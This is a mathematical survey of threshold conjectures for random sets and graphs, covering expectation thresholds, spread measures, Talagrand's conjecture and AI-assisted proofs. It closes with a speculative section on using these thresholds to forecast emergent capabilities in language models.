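The modified threshold is the fractional expectation threshold q_f of the property of containing H. Some optimal weighted cover treats all vertices alike, so it gives every copy of a graph J the same weight w_J. Every copy of H then gives the same constraint, that the sum over J of w_J times the number of copies of J in H is at least 1. Since there is only one constraint, the expected total weight in G(n,p) is minimized by putting all the weight on the subgraph J with the smallest ratio of expected copies in G(n,p)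 to copies in H.

The theorem of Mossel and colleagues is thus the graph case of the fractional theorem, and they have a short proof by spread. Pick a copy of H on the n vertices uniformly at random. By symmetry, it is equally likely to contain any given copy of J, so it contains a fixed one with probability

N_J(H) / N_J(K_n),

where N_J(H) is the number of copies of J in H and K_n is the complete graph on n vertices. If p is at least the modified threshold and J has s edges, this ratio is at most 2p^s, so the uniform distribution on copies of H is (2p)-spread.

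Dubroff and colleagues conjecture that q_f is at most a constant times p_E, which, together with the fractional theorem, would imply the second conjecture. Their conjecture is equivalent to a counting problem about a single graph H, which is to show that no graph J has more copies in H than it has on average in G(n,p) when p is a large enough constant times p_E(H).

### Disjoint copies are harmless

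Let p₁ be defined like p_E, but with an expected count of 1, as in the 2006 definition, instead of 1/2. It lies between p_E and 2p_E, and using it avoids some factors of two below.

The conjecture is easy to check when J is a single edge. Suppose H has m edges, and let M = n(n−1)/2 be the number of possible edges. There are at most C(M,m) ≤ (eM/m)^m copies of H in K_n. At p₁ the expected number of copies of H is at least 1, so (eMp₁/m)^m ≥ 1. Therefore m ≤ eMp₁, which means that H has at most e times as many edges as G(n,p₁) has on average.

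A similar count bounds the number of vertex-disjoint copies of a connected graph J in H. If H contains b such copies, their union is a subgraph of H, so its expected count at p₁ is also at least 1. There are at most N_J(K_n)^b/b! such unions in K_n. Since b! ≥ (b/e)^b, b is at most e times the expected number of copies of J in G(n,p₁). Dubroff and colleagues use an estimate of this kind, as does later work.

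If H contains far too many copies of J, most of them must overlap. In a star, for example, all two-edge paths go through the centre, so no two are disjoint. The hard part of proving the second conjecture is controlling such overlaps.

### Two extra logarithms in 2025

In August 2025, Dubroff and colleagues proved that q_f is at most a constant times p_E log² n for every graph H. Combined with the fractional theorem, this gives

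p_c(H) ≤ K p_E(H) log v_H log² n.

They count the copies of J in H by building J in stages and bounding the number of ways to extend a partial copy at each stage. Each stage adds a group of vertices for which the expected number of extensions is at least 1, but once some of them are in place, the expected number of ways to add the rest is below 1. So if many extensions overlapped, their union would be too rare in the random graph to be a subgraph of H.

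One of the extra logarithms arises because the proof uses the largest possible number of extensions at every stage, although the typical number should be much smaller. The other arises because the pieces of an overlapping union may each have many automorphisms (rearrangements of the vertices that preserve all edges) that the union lacks. To limit this effect, Dubroff and colleagues prove that a graph with very many automorphisms contains a large sunflower, in a sense adapted to graphs. Their bound applies to sunflowers with more than 4 log n petals. They conjecture that it holds for sunflowers of every size and think that removing the second logarithm would probably require this.

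For p_E < 1/(3n) they lose only a constant, so the second conjecture holds there. This range is restrictive. At p = 1/(3n), a cycle of length k has expected count at most 3^(−k)/(2k), less than 1/2, so H must be a forest. A tree with k vertices has expected count at most n·3^(−(k−1)), which limits k to about log n. When n is one million, no tree in H can have more than 14 vertices.

In a companion paper, Dubroff and colleagues instead restricted J and allowed any H. They proved the conjectured bound on the number of copies of J when J is a clique (a complete graph), a cycle, or a forest of bounded degree. The clique case turned out not to be hard, but they describe the forest case as quite hard and the cycle case as rather hard even given the result for paths.

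### Graphs that leave some vertices out

*Thresholds vs. expectation thresholds for non-spanning graphs* (2026) concerns graphs H with fewer than n vertices. Isolated vertices are the reason that the threshold for perfect matchings is a logarithmic factor above the expectation threshold, but they may not prevent a copy of H from appearing, since the copy can avoid them.

The expected number of matchings that cover only 90% of the vertices becomes large near average degree 1.47, and smaller matchings give lower values. The actual threshold for large n is near average degree 2.75, according to a formula of Karp and Sipser for the largest matching in a sparse random graph. The two values differ by a factor of about 1.9 whether n is a million or a billion. For perfect matchings, the corresponding factor is 5.2 at a million vertices and grows without limit as n increases.

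### Removing one logarithm

In September 2026, Tran (2026), in *Fractional expectation thresholds and the "second" Kahn–Kalai conjecture*, reduced the loss for general graphs to a single logarithm. If H has m ≥ 2 edges, the theorem gives

q_f ≤ C p_E log m and p_c ≤ C p_E log² m

for a universal constant C. The proof is short. Where Dubroff and colleagues fix one J and count its extensions, Tran takes H apart once, in a way that works for every J simultaneously.

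Let a = 64e p₁, and let S be a uniformly random copy of H. If S is not a-spread, some set A of edges lies in S with probability above a^|A|. Give each set A the score

P(S contains A) / a^|A|,

and choose a set with the highest score, which is then more than 1. Its edges form a subgraph of H, which Tran calls the core.

**The core is small.** Suppose that H has m edges and the core has t. The probability that S contains a given copy of the core is the number of copies of the core in H divided by the number in K_n. The first number is at most C(m,t) ≤ (em/t)^t, since a copy is a choice of t of the m edges. The core is a subgraph of H, so its expected count at p₁ is at least 1, and K_n contains at least p₁^(−t) copies of it. Hence

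1 < score ≤ (em/t)^t · (p₁/a)^t = (m/(64t))^t,

and t is less than m/64.

**The rest is spread.** Suppose we already know that S contains a particular copy T of the core. For any set U of further edges, the conditional probability that S contains U as well is

P(S contains T ∪ U) / P(S contains T) = a^|U| · (score of T ∪ U)/(score of T).

No set has a higher score than T, so this is at most a^|U|. Therefore, given the core, the remaining edges of the random copy are a-spread.

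Tran then treats the core in the same way as H. If a random copy of the core is not a-spread, it has its own core with less than 1/64 of its edges, and so on until a core is a-spread. One can then build a random copy of H by choosing a random copy of the last core, extending it to a random copy of the core before it, and continuing up to H. By symmetry, the result is a uniformly random copy of H, and each extension adds a block of edges that is a-spread given everything chosen before.

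If the copy contains a fixed set of s edges, each of those edges lies in one of the L blocks. There are L^s ways to assign the edges to blocks, and each assignment has probability at most a^s, so the copy contains the set with probability at most (La)^s. The copy of H is therefore (La)-spread. Each core has less than 1/64 of the edges of the graph before it, so L is at most 1 + (log m)/(log 64), which is the source of the only logarithm in the theorem.

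A graph with a million edges has at most four blocks, so the uniform distribution is spread with a value of at most 4 × 64e p₁, or about 700 p₁. Most of this factor comes from the constant 64e ≈ 174. If the conjecture of Dubroff and colleagues holds with a constant no larger than 64e, there is no first core and the extra logarithm disappears.

### Regular graphs and trees

Tran also proved that the uniform distribution on copies of H is spread with a value of at most

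C Δ^(2/d) p₁,

where Δ is the maximum degree of H and d is the highest average degree of any subgraph of H. If d is at least log Δ, the factor Δ^(2/d) is at most e² ≈ 7.4, so the second conjecture holds for all such graphs. If every vertex of H has the same degree, then d = Δ and the factor never exceeds 2.1.

Let J be a connected graph with v vertices and s edges. The proof bounds the number of placements of J in H in two ways. Placing J one vertex at a time, as in the spread argument for spanning trees, gives at most nΔ^(v−1) placements. For the second bound, let b be the maximum number of disjoint copies of J in H, and fix b such copies. Every copy of J in H shares a vertex with one of these, since otherwise it could be added to them. Each placement can therefore start from one of their bv vertices, which gives at most bv²Δ^(v−1) placements. The estimate for disjoint copies gives b ≤ e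 n^v p₁^s.

Each count, divided by n^v, gives a bound on the spread per edge. With x = (v−1)/s, the better of the two is at most a constant times

Δ^x · min(n^(−x), p₁).

If x ≤ 2/d, the bound with p₁ is enough, because Δ^x is at most Δ^(2/d). If x is larger, then (Δ/n)^x is at most (Δ/n)^(2/d). The subgraph of H with average degree d must have expected count at least 1 at p₁, so n^(−2/d) ≤ p₁, and the bound is again Δ^(2/d) p₁.

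A tree has average degree below 2, so for trees this theorem loses a factor of more than Δ. The simpler argument from the 2019 paper shows that a random copy of a spanning tree is (e²Δ/n)-spread. When Δ ≥ log n, this is within a factor of e⁴ ≈ 55 of p₁, because the tree contains a star with Δ leaves, and requiring an expected count of 1 for this star gives p₁ ≥ Δ/(e²n). If Δ grows more slowly than log n, p₁ can be as low as order 1/n, and the simpler argument then loses a factor of order Δ. This happens, for example, for a long path with one vertex of degree √(log n).

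Tran's third theorem removes this loss for all trees H, with the same constant for every degree. It implies that p_c is at most a constant times p_E log n for every spanning tree. For trees of bounded degree, p_E is of order 1/n, so the theorem recovers the (log n)/n bound for a single tree, but not Montgomery's result that all such trees appear at once.

Tran counts the copies of a small tree J in H by bounding a sum over all trees J at once. Each J contributes its number of placements in H times x to the power of its number of edges, where x = 1/(2^15 n p₁), and the total is at most 8n. Summing over all trees allows recursion, because a subtree of H that contains a chosen root is built by choosing independently in each branch below the root. The proof compares each rooted sum with its largest term, then uses the bound on disjoint copies to show that these largest terms are small on average.

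Dubroff and colleagues asked whether, for every H, their result for forests of bounded degree extends to trees J of any degree. Tran answers this only when H is a tree.

### Paying for the logarithm once

For general graphs, Tran's bound on p_c has two logarithmic factors because two steps of the proof each introduce one. Combining the L blocks into one spread distribution contributes a factor of L, and applying the fractional theorem to the result contributes a factor of log m. Tran proposes letting the random graph absorb the blocks one at a time instead.

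This requires a new conjecture. Let B be an a-spread random set with at most r elements, and let W be an independent random set of density p, where p is at least C a log(2r). The conjecture is that one can construct B ∪ W and a random set of density p + Ca together so that the second set contains the first with probability at least 3/4. Adding B to a sufficiently dense random set would then have no more effect than slightly increasing its density. The condition on p is natural because a random set needs about this density to hit every block in the block example.

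If this is true, the second conjecture would follow. The proof would start by adding a random graph of density about a log m to the random copy of H. Each of the L blocks of H then raises the density by only Ca, and since L is of order log m, the total is still of order a log m. The new conjecture also directly implies the fractional theorem, so it must be at least as hard to prove.

Tran reports verifying it when B is a uniformly random spanning tree of a graph, is a uniformly random set of fixed size, or has one of several other distributions with strong negative dependence. A random perfect matching is not in any of these classes, because the presence of one edge makes any disjoint edge slightly more likely.

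### The OpenAI result

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an unreleased model. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists "The second Kahn–Kalai conjecture with an edge-count bound" as number 176. According to a README cited in the catalogue, the manuscripts are at different stages of verification. An edge-count bound uses the logarithm of the number of edges of H, as Tran's version of the conjecture does. This choice affects only the constant.

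A bound p_c ≤ K p_E log m for every H would remove the remaining logarithm from Tran's bound on p_c. It would not by itself decide the stronger conjecture of Dubroff and colleagues, because, since q_f ≤ p_c, it implies only that q_f ≤ K p_E log m, which Tran had already proved. Whether q_f can exceed p_E by more than a constant factor is a separate question, as is how q_f compares with q.

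## Weighted and unweighted covers: Talagrand's conjecture, 2010–2026

Talagrand raised the question of how q_f compares with q in 2010, in the same paper as the fractional version of the Kahn–Kalai conjecture. He conjectured that there is a universal constant L such that, for every non-trivial increasing family F,

q_f ≤ L q.

In other words, if F has a weighted cover of cost at most 1/2 at p, it also has an ordinary cover of cost at most 1/2 at p/L. For majority voting among five people, the ratio q_f/q is only about 1.03. Fischer and Person recall that Talagrand called the question "a very nice problem of combinatorics".

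Until 2022, Talagrand's conjecture was the expected route from the fractional theorem of Frankston and colleagues to the Kahn–Kalai conjecture, but Park and Pham's proof did not need it. Their theorem also showed that the ratio q_f/q is at most K log ℓ, because q_f ≤ p_c ≤ K q log ℓ. There was little reason to think that this logarithm was necessary. In the example of the 1,000 blocks, p_c is seven times q, but q_f is between 0.00999 and 0.01, which is nearly equal to q.

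Talagrand's conjecture remained interesting partly because it would give ordinary covers, which lack the exact dual that spread measures provide for weighted covers, an approximate one. Every family would have either an ordinary cover of cost at most 1/2 at p/L or a (2p)-spread measure. By September 2026, it was also the only step missing from a proof of Talagrand's discrete convexity conjecture, a statement about unions of typical sets.

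### Weights on single elements

Talagrand proved the case in which only single-element sets have nonzero weight. The following short argument shows how an ordinary cover can replace a weighted one.

We number the elements in order of decreasing weight, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and suppose that the cost p(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) is at most 1/2. For every k, we list all k-element subsets of the first k/p elements (rounded down). If a member I of F contained none of the listed sets, its k-th element would come after position k/p for every k. The weight of that element would then be at most the average weight between positions (k−1)/p and k/p, which is p times the total weight in that stretch. The weights in I would therefore total at most p(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) ≤ 1/2. But they total at least 1, so every member of F contains a listed set, and the list is a cover.

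There are at most (e/p)^k listed sets of size k. At density p/L, they contribute at most (e/L)^k in total, and the sum over all k is at most 1/2 if L = 3e ≈ 8.2. The weighted cover used only single elements, but the ordinary cover that replaces it needs larger sets.

DeMarco and Kahn were the first after Talagrand to study further special cases. Frankston, Kahn and Park then proved the conjecture for weights on pairs, a case Talagrand had suggested as a harder test. *Some results on fractional vs. expectation thresholds* surveys such cases and adds new ones. Fischer and Person (2025) do the same in *Further remarks on fractional vs. expectation thresholds*.

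### Large sets are easy to replace

A standard way to turn a weighted cover into an ordinary one is to choose each set S at random with probability proportional to its weight. If X has N elements, F has at most 2^N members, so multiplying the weights by a number of order N is enough for the chosen sets to cover all of them. This multiplies the weighted sum of p^|S| by the same factor.

Lowering the density offsets this if the sets are large. With N = 1,000,000, the weights have to increase by a factor of about 1.4 million to cover every member that gets at least half its weight from large sets. Dividing the density by 4 makes the contribution to the total from each set with 12 or more elements at least 16 million times smaller. So only sets with up to 11 elements are a problem here, and in general only sets with up to order log N elements.

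For small sets, progress came from Park and Pham's theorem on selector processes, which Bednorz, Martynek and Meller had strengthened. Dubroff, Kahn and Park (2024), in *Note on a conjecture of Talagrand*, deduced that if every set with positive weight has at most t elements, q_f exceeds q by at most a factor polynomial in t. Pham reduced this factor to order log(2t). With t of order log N, the random choice for large sets and Pham's bound for small ones together give

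q_f ≤ C q log log N

for large N, where C is a universal constant.

In Pham's theorem, each member of F has its own total weight of 1, distributed over its elements in any way. Suppose that F has no ordinary cover of cost at most 1/2 at q, and let R be a random set of density 16sq, where s is a positive whole number and 16sq ≤ 1. Then, with probability at least 1/3, R contains at least a fraction 1 − 2^(−s) of the weight of some member.

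Each increase of s by one adds 16q to the density and halves the fraction of the weight that R may miss. The Park–Pham theorem is, up to the constant, the extreme case in which the weight is spread evenly over a minimal element inside I and 2^s > ℓ. A set that misses less than 1/ℓ of this weight contains the whole minimal element, and the required density is of order q log ℓ.

### Park's bound of September 2026

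The bound log log N still depends on the size of the ground set. Park (2026), in *A dimension-free comparison between expectation thresholds and fractional expectation thresholds*, removed this dependence by proving that

q_f ≤ K q · max{1, log log(1/q)}.

This is at least as strong as the earlier bound, up to the constant. The N single elements always form a cover, so q is at least 1/(2N).

Let λ be a weighted cover of cost at most 1/2 at p. We may assume that the empty set has no weight. For each member I, define a distribution on its elements by choosing a set S inside I with probability proportional to |S| λ(S), and then an element of S uniformly. Let R be a random set of density p/32, and say that R nearly contains S if it misses less than a fraction 2/2^s of S.

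If 2^s is at least 2 log₂(32/p), nearly containing S is hardly more likely than containing it. For a set of size k, the probability is at most (4p/32)^k = (p/8)^k. The expected sum of |S| λ(S) over all nearly contained sets is therefore at most

Σ λ(S) |S| (p/8)^|S| ≤ Σ λ(S) (p/4)^|S| ≤ 1/8,

since |S| ≤ 2^|S|. By Markov's inequality, this sum is below 1/2 with probability at least 3/4.

When that happens, the following argument applies to every member I of F. The sum of |S| λ(S) over sets S inside I is at least 1, so more than half of it comes from sets that R does not nearly contain. R misses at least a fraction 2/2^s of each of those sets, and so more than a fraction 2^(−s) of the distribution on I. Therefore, with probability at least 3/4, R captures less than a fraction 1 − 2^(−s) of the distribution on every member of F. By Pham's theorem, this probability would be at most 2/3 if F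 had no ordinary cover of cost at most 1/2 at q = p/(512s), so F has such a cover.

One logarithm comes from the condition on 2^s and the other from solving that condition for s. The loss is 512s, which is 3,072 for p = 10^-6 and 5,120 for p = 10^-100.

That same month, in *Thresholds and spread in set systems of bounded VC-dimension*, Shangguan (2026) bounded the ratio by a constant times log(d+1), where d ≥ 1 is the VC-dimension of the family of minimal elements. This proves Talagrand's conjecture for families with bounded d.

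### Multiplying two covers

Fang and Wang (2026), in *A Log-Star Comparison Between Expectation Threshold and Fractional Expectation Threshold*, proved that

q_f ≤ 64 log₂*(N+2) q.

Here log₂* x is the number of times one has to take the base-2 logarithm, starting from x, before the result is at most 1. It is 5 when x is a million and stays at 5 up to x = 2^65536, a number with almost 20,000 digits.

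The proof builds the ordinary cover one set at a time, without using selector processes. Each set U adds q^|U| to the cover's total, so the proof requires a way to find sets that contribute enough to justify the amount they add.

Let H be the family of minimal elements that are still uncovered. Two weighted covers of H, with weights λ(S) and η(T), can be multiplied by adding weight λ(S)η(T) to the union S ∪ T for every pair S and T. A member of H contains S ∪ T exactly when it contains both S and T, so the new weights inside it add up to the product of the two old sums. Both old sums are at least 1, so their product is too, and the new weights also form a weighted cover of H.

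Let λ be a weighted cover of H with the lowest cost at some density r, and let Z be that cost. Let η be a weighted cover that costs at most B < 1 at the slightly higher density r + q. The product of λ and η must cost at least Z at r, but it would cost less than BZ if the sets in λ never overlapped those in η. So there must be many overlaps, and since η has a low cost, some set U must be contained in sets that make up a large part of λ.

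To find out how large a part, let c(U) be the cost at r of those sets in λ that contain U, so that c(∅) = Z. The cost of S ∪ T at r is r^|S| r^|T| r^(−|S∩T|), and the last factor can be expanded as a sum over the subsets U of S ∩ T:

r^(−|S∩T|) = (1 + (1−r)/r)^|S∩T| = Σ ((1−r)/r)^|U|.

Adding up over S first shows that the product costs

Σ η(T) r^|T| · Σ ((1−r)/r)^|U| c(U),

where the outer sum is over all T and the inner one over all U ⊆ T.

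Suppose that c(U) were below (Z/B) q^|U| for every non-empty U. By the binomial theorem, the non-empty sets U would then contribute less than

(Z/B) · Σ η(T) [(r + q(1−r))^|T| − r^|T|].

Let A be the cost of η at r. Since r + q(1−r) is at most r + q, where η costs at most B, this contribution is at most (Z/B)(B − A). The empty set contributes ZA. The whole product would therefore cost less than

ZA + Z − ZA/B,

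which is less than Z because B < 1. This contradicts the choice of λ. So there is a non-empty set U with

q^|U| ≤ B · c(U)/Z.

Fang and Wang call U a core. Once U is added to the unweighted cover, every member of H that contains U is covered. No remaining member contains a set that includes U, so those sets can be dropped from λ, which lowers its cost by c(U). If this removes a fraction f of the weighted cost, adding U increases the cost of the unweighted cover by at most Bf.

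After adding each core, one recomputes the minimum-cost λ for what is left of H and looks for another core. The other cover, η, can stay the same. Because a fraction f is at most −log(1−f), the costs of the cores needed to reduce the weighted cost from Z to ε add up to at most B(1 + log(Z/ε)).

### Why so few rounds are enough

At the end of such a round, λ is a cover with very small total weight at density r. In the next round, λ replaces η, B is much smaller, and the density drops by another q. Each further addition to the cover then has proportionally less weight.

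At density p/32 the original weighted cover costs at most 1/64, because every set in it has at least one element. Fang and Wang spend 1/16 in the first round and half as much in each later one, so they never spend more than 1/8 in total. If a round starts with weighted cost z and has budget β, the cost after it is at most z e^(1−β/z):

| Round | Budget | Weighted cost after the round, at most |
|---|---|---|
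| Start | – | 0.016 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 0.00078 |
| 2 | 1/32 | 8×10^-21 |
| 3 | 1/64 | about 10^(−9×10^17) |

Once the weighted cost is below 1/(32(N+2)), a random choice of sets can cover the remaining members, even if the remaining sets are small. Choose each set S independently with probability 1 − e^(−aλ(S)), where a = (N+2) log 2. The chosen sets fail to cover a given member with probability at most e^(−a) = 2^(−N)/4, so they cover every remaining member with probability at least 3/4. Their expected cost is at most 0.022, so some choice covers every remaining member at a cost of at most 1/4. Together with the cores, this gives an ordinary cover that has cost less than 3/8.

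With d rounds, the argument works for q = p/(64d). According to the table, two rounds are enough for a ground set of up to 4×10^18 elements, so q_f is at most 128q in this range. The general bound, stated for all N, is weaker here.

A refinement replaces N by ℓ and lowers the constant, giving q_f ≤ 9 log₂*(ℓ) q. The bound is 36q for every ℓ from 17 to 65,536. Park and Vondrák's version of the 2022 theorem already gave 45q for ℓ = 1,000 and 75q for ℓ = 65,536, so the gain is modest for families of ordinary size.

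OpenAI's GPT-6 developed the main proof under the guidance of Fang and Wang, who checked it. The two had proposed a deeper version of the sunflower argument of Alweiss and colleagues. Fang supplied several candidate probabilities for selecting the core, and GPT-6 refined the selection argument. GPT-6 alone produced the proofs of the refinements, which Fang and Wang rewrote for human readers. The mathematical ideas behind Park's bound were Park's own, and generative AI helped only with revising the text.

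### The full conjecture

Fang and Wang released their note on 25 September 2026. OpenAI already had a manuscript dated 23 September, "Integral and fractional expectation thresholds are equivalent", which proves Talagrand's conjecture in full, for every non-trivial increasing family and with a universal constant. OpenAI published it in October as part of a large release of mathematical results. Family 175 of the *OpenAI Math Collection* covers "Talagrand's expectation thresholds, discrete convexity, and graph decompositions". Fang and Wang accept that the manuscript supersedes their bound and keep their note for historical reference.

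OpenAI had tried an unreleased model on about 4,000 problems, and the release consisted of 722 papers on 372 of them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took as much computation as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI put the papers in a public GitHub repository, along with computer-checkable versions of many proofs in the language Lean. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results four days after the release. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. It published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

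OpenAI's theorem answers Perkins's question of whether any application needs the 2022 theorem rather than the fractional one. No application needs it to find an order of magnitude, because the two upper bounds always agree within a constant factor. A spread measure can in principle always give the order of q, although finding a good one may still be hard.

For graphs, Kahn and Kalai's question of whether q is at most a constant times p_E is now equivalent to Dubroff and colleagues' conjecture about q_f.

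### Discrete convexity

Talagrand's interest in covers came partly from geometry. In 1995 he conjectured, roughly, that adding a large set in a high-dimensional space to itself a fixed number of times gives a set with a large convex part, whatever the dimension. Hua, Song and Tudose proved this in *On Talagrand's Convexity Conjecture* (2026). Talagrand, who had not expected to live to see a proof, told Scientific American that it was the most extraordinary result of his life.

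The discrete version replaces addition with union. Let A be a family of subsets of X, not necessarily increasing, such that a p-random subset of X belongs to A with probability at least 1 − 1/(2k). Call a set exceptional if it is not contained in the union of any k members of A. The discrete convexity conjecture is that, for some universal constants k and L, the exceptional sets always have an ordinary cover G with Σ_{S∈G} (p/L)^{|S|} ≤ 1/2. Such a cover would give an elementary reason why exceptional sets are rare.

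The 1,000 blocks show why unions help. Let A consist of the sets that miss at least one block. At density 0.07, a random set belongs to A with probability about 1/2. For k = 1, the exceptional sets are those that hit every block, and they have no ordinary cover of cost at most 1/2 until the density falls to 0.00999. For k = 2, there are no exceptional sets, because any set J is the union of J without its elements in the first block and J without its elements in the second, and both belong to A.

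A similar effect occurs in random graphs. A perfect matching on a million vertices appears at average degree 14.2 because it needs every vertex. Half of the matching, covering half the vertices, appears at an average degree of about 0.87, however large n is. Ascoli, He, Park and Talagrand conjectured that every graph H on at most n vertices can be split into a fixed number of pieces whose thresholds are at most a constant times q. This would give what the discrete convexity conjecture predicts for graph containment. Yang (2026) proved in *Graph Decompositions at the Expectation Threshold* that order log log n pieces are always enough. A fixed number is enough if the vertices of H can be ordered so that each has at most a constant times (log n)/(log log n) later neighbours.

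Hua and colleagues deduced a discrete result with k = 3 from the geometric theorem, but it gives a cover only at density p^L, not at p/L. If p is 0.01, even L = 2 lowers the density to 0.0001.

### Two random sets that contain a spread one

In September 2026 Chen Li, guiding an AI agent, proved the discrete convexity conjecture for weighted covers. Li's theorem needs only k = 2 and a probability above 1/2. In one form, which Yang uses for graphs, one can construct any random set I with a p-spread distribution together with two p-random sets R₁ and R₂ so that I always lies inside R₁ ∪ R₂, though R₁ and R₂ need not be independent.

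The result about weighted covers follows by contradiction. Suppose the exceptional sets have no weighted cover of cost at most 1/2 at p/2. By duality, there is a p-spread measure on these sets. Let I be a random set drawn from this measure, and construct R₁ and R₂. Each belongs to A with probability above 1/2, so both do with positive probability. In that case I lies in the union of two members of A, so it is not exceptional.

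After being given Li's paper, GPT-6 Astra found another proof of Li's result, which Park and Talagrand explain in *AI's solution of Conjecture 9.1* (2026). The title refers to a conjecture in Talagrand's 2010 paper other than the comparison of q_f with q, which the note still lists as open.

Conjecture 9.1 is about random halves. One may assume that A contains every subset of each of its members, because adding these subsets does not change which sets are exceptional. For a set J, let θ(J) be the probability that A contains a random half of J, in which each element of J appears independently with probability 1/2. If θ(J) is above 1/2, then for some split of J both halves belong to A, and J is not exceptional. Let μ be the probability that a p-random subset belongs to A. The model proved that, for every (p/(1−p))-spread random set J,

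log μ ≤ the average of log θ(J).

If μ is above 1/2, some J in the support must have θ(J) above 1/2, so no such spread measure can be supported entirely on the exceptional sets.

The proof expresses membership in A as a polynomial. Each element of X has a variable, equal to 1 if the element is present and 0 if it is absent. Exactly one polynomial P is linear in each variable and equals 1 for members of A and 0 for all other sets. The proof then sets the variable of each element outside J to p, and that of each element of J to 1 or 2p − 1, independently and with equal probability. Every variable has mean p, so the mean of P is μ.

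What Park and Talagrand call the "extraordinarily clever" part is the observation that P vanishes unless the elements of J with value 1 form a member of A. If they don't, no set that contains them belongs to A either. Fixing those variables at 1 therefore leaves a polynomial that is 0 whenever the others are 0 or 1, and such a polynomial is 0 everywhere. So P is non-zero with probability at most θ(J), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

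μ² ≤ θ(J) · (the mean of P² for this J).

The spread condition ensures that the last factor, averaged over J, is at most μ. Taking logarithms and averaging over J gives the theorem.

Li's theorem gives a weighted cover of the exceptional sets with cost at most 1/2 at density p/2. Park's bound converts this into an ordinary cover at a density lower by a factor of order log log(1/p), and Fang and Wang's bound does the same with a factor of order log₂* N. OpenAI's theorem lowers the density by only a constant factor L, so the exceptional sets have an ordinary cover of cost at most 1/2 at density p/(2L). The discrete convexity conjecture is therefore true with k = 2.

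## Could counting say where an AI capability will appear?

The Park–Pham theorem applies to any finite set, so the elements could also be the parts of an AI capability. Language models sometimes gain a capability, such as adding long numbers, within a short stretch of training or from one model size to the next, although researchers disagree about how often the jump is only an effect of how they score the answers. Forecasters would like to know at what scale a jump will occur, and the theorem is about where a transition occurs.

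In the translation to AI, X is a set of components that a model could learn, such as facts, grammatical rules or attention heads (parts of the network that pick out relevant earlier words). The random subset is the components the model has learned in one training run. The family F contains every collection that is enough for the capability, and its minimal elements are the collections that would no longer be enough if any component were removed. The density p is the average fraction of components learned in a run, which rises with training. The threshold p_c is the value of p at which half of all training runs would have the capability.

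The theorem assumes that elements enter the random subset independently. Training does not choose components that way, and nobody has proved the theorem for trained models, so any forecast of this kind rests on an analogy. A separate question is how accurate the forecast would be if the analogy were perfect.

### Three toy capabilities

The three capabilities below are invented illustrations, not models of real ones.

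The first needs ten particular components. A run has all ten with probability p^10, and there is only one set to cover, so q = p_c = 2^(−1/10) ≈ 0.933.

The second can be reached by any of 1,000 routes, each with ten components of its own. The expected number of complete routes is 1,000p^10, which equals 1/2 at p ≈ 0.468. This value of p is q, because a non-empty set can cover at most one route, and a set with fewer than ten components would add more to the total. The probability of at least one complete route is 1 − (1 − p^10)^1000, which equals 1/2 at p_c ≈ 0.483.

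The third needs 1,000 parts, and any of 100 components can supply each part. This is the earlier example of 1,000 blocks of 100 elements, with q ≈ 0.010 and p_c ≈ 0.070.

Developers plan in units of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. If p grows in proportion to compute^α, a factor r in p corresponds to a factor r^(1/α) in compute:

| Toy capability | q | p_c | p_c/q | Ratio in compute, α = 0.5 | Ratio in compute, α = 0.2 |
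|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fixed components | 0.933 | 0.933 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any of 1,000 routes | 0.468 | 0.483 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 parts with 100 alternatives each | 0.010 | 0.070 | 7 | 49 | about 17,000 |

For the first two capabilities, counting gives an excellent forecast. For the third, a forecaster who used q as the estimate would be off by a factor of 49 or 17,000 in compute. The forecaster also couldn't tell which kind of capability this was without working out p_c some other way. The theorem only puts p_c between q and an upper bound, and the best upper bound given earlier for these blocks is 0.362, or 36 times q. In compute, that range spans a factor of about 1,300 at α = 0.5 and about 60 million at α = 0.2.

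Converting p to compute also widens the transition. The probability of having the third capability rises from 1% to 99% as p roughly doubles, from 0.052 to 0.109. That doubling takes about 4 times as much compute at α = 0.5 and nearly 40 times as much at α = 0.2.

Both values of α are assumptions, but a simple model of learning can produce them. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) summarises the quanta model of Michaud and colleagues, in which a network either has a skill or lacks it, and the frequencies of skills in the data follow a power law. Suppose the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−2), and a network learns a skill after a fixed number of examples of it. Then the number of skills learned grows like the square root of the amount of data. For a network of fixed size, compute is proportional to data, so α = 0.5.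 Frequencies proportional to k^(−5) give α = 0.2.

In the quanta model, however, components do not all have the same probability p of being present. At any moment, common skills are almost certainly present and rare ones almost certainly absent. Park and Vondrák's version of the theorem allows a different probability for each element, but a forecaster would then need to know how common every relevant component is.

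### How well trained models fit the assumptions

The theorem requires an increasing property, so adding a component must never destroy the capability. The forecast also requires p to keep rising. Training guarantees neither condition. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, examined saved checkpoints of Pythia, a series of open language models. The 70-million-parameter model learned induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time, but later partly lost it, and its induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36. Such losses may be uncommon. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, assumed that a Pythia model keeps any capability it acquires, and found this to be true for the tasks they studied.

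Larger models can also do worse than smaller ones. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of size because a smaller share of runs succeeded, while the average among successful runs kept rising. Zhao and colleagues suggest that capabilities compete for capacity in small models. If so, adding one component can displace another, and the property is no longer increasing. Using decreasing properties instead would not help much, since estimates from expected counts can then be off by far more than a logarithmic factor.

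The same experiments support the random-subset picture in one respect. Models of equal size fall into two clusters, one with the capability and one without, and the share in the successful cluster changes gradually. Zhao and colleagues also saw this in a real language model. They randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 different ways, then continued training each copy on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 5% exam questions, most of the 80 copies scored near zero. With 10%, there were two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies were around that level or better. Similarly, as p passes p_c, a growing share of random subsets has a given increasing property. But finding the point where half the runs succeed takes many runs, which is too expensive for the largest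 models.

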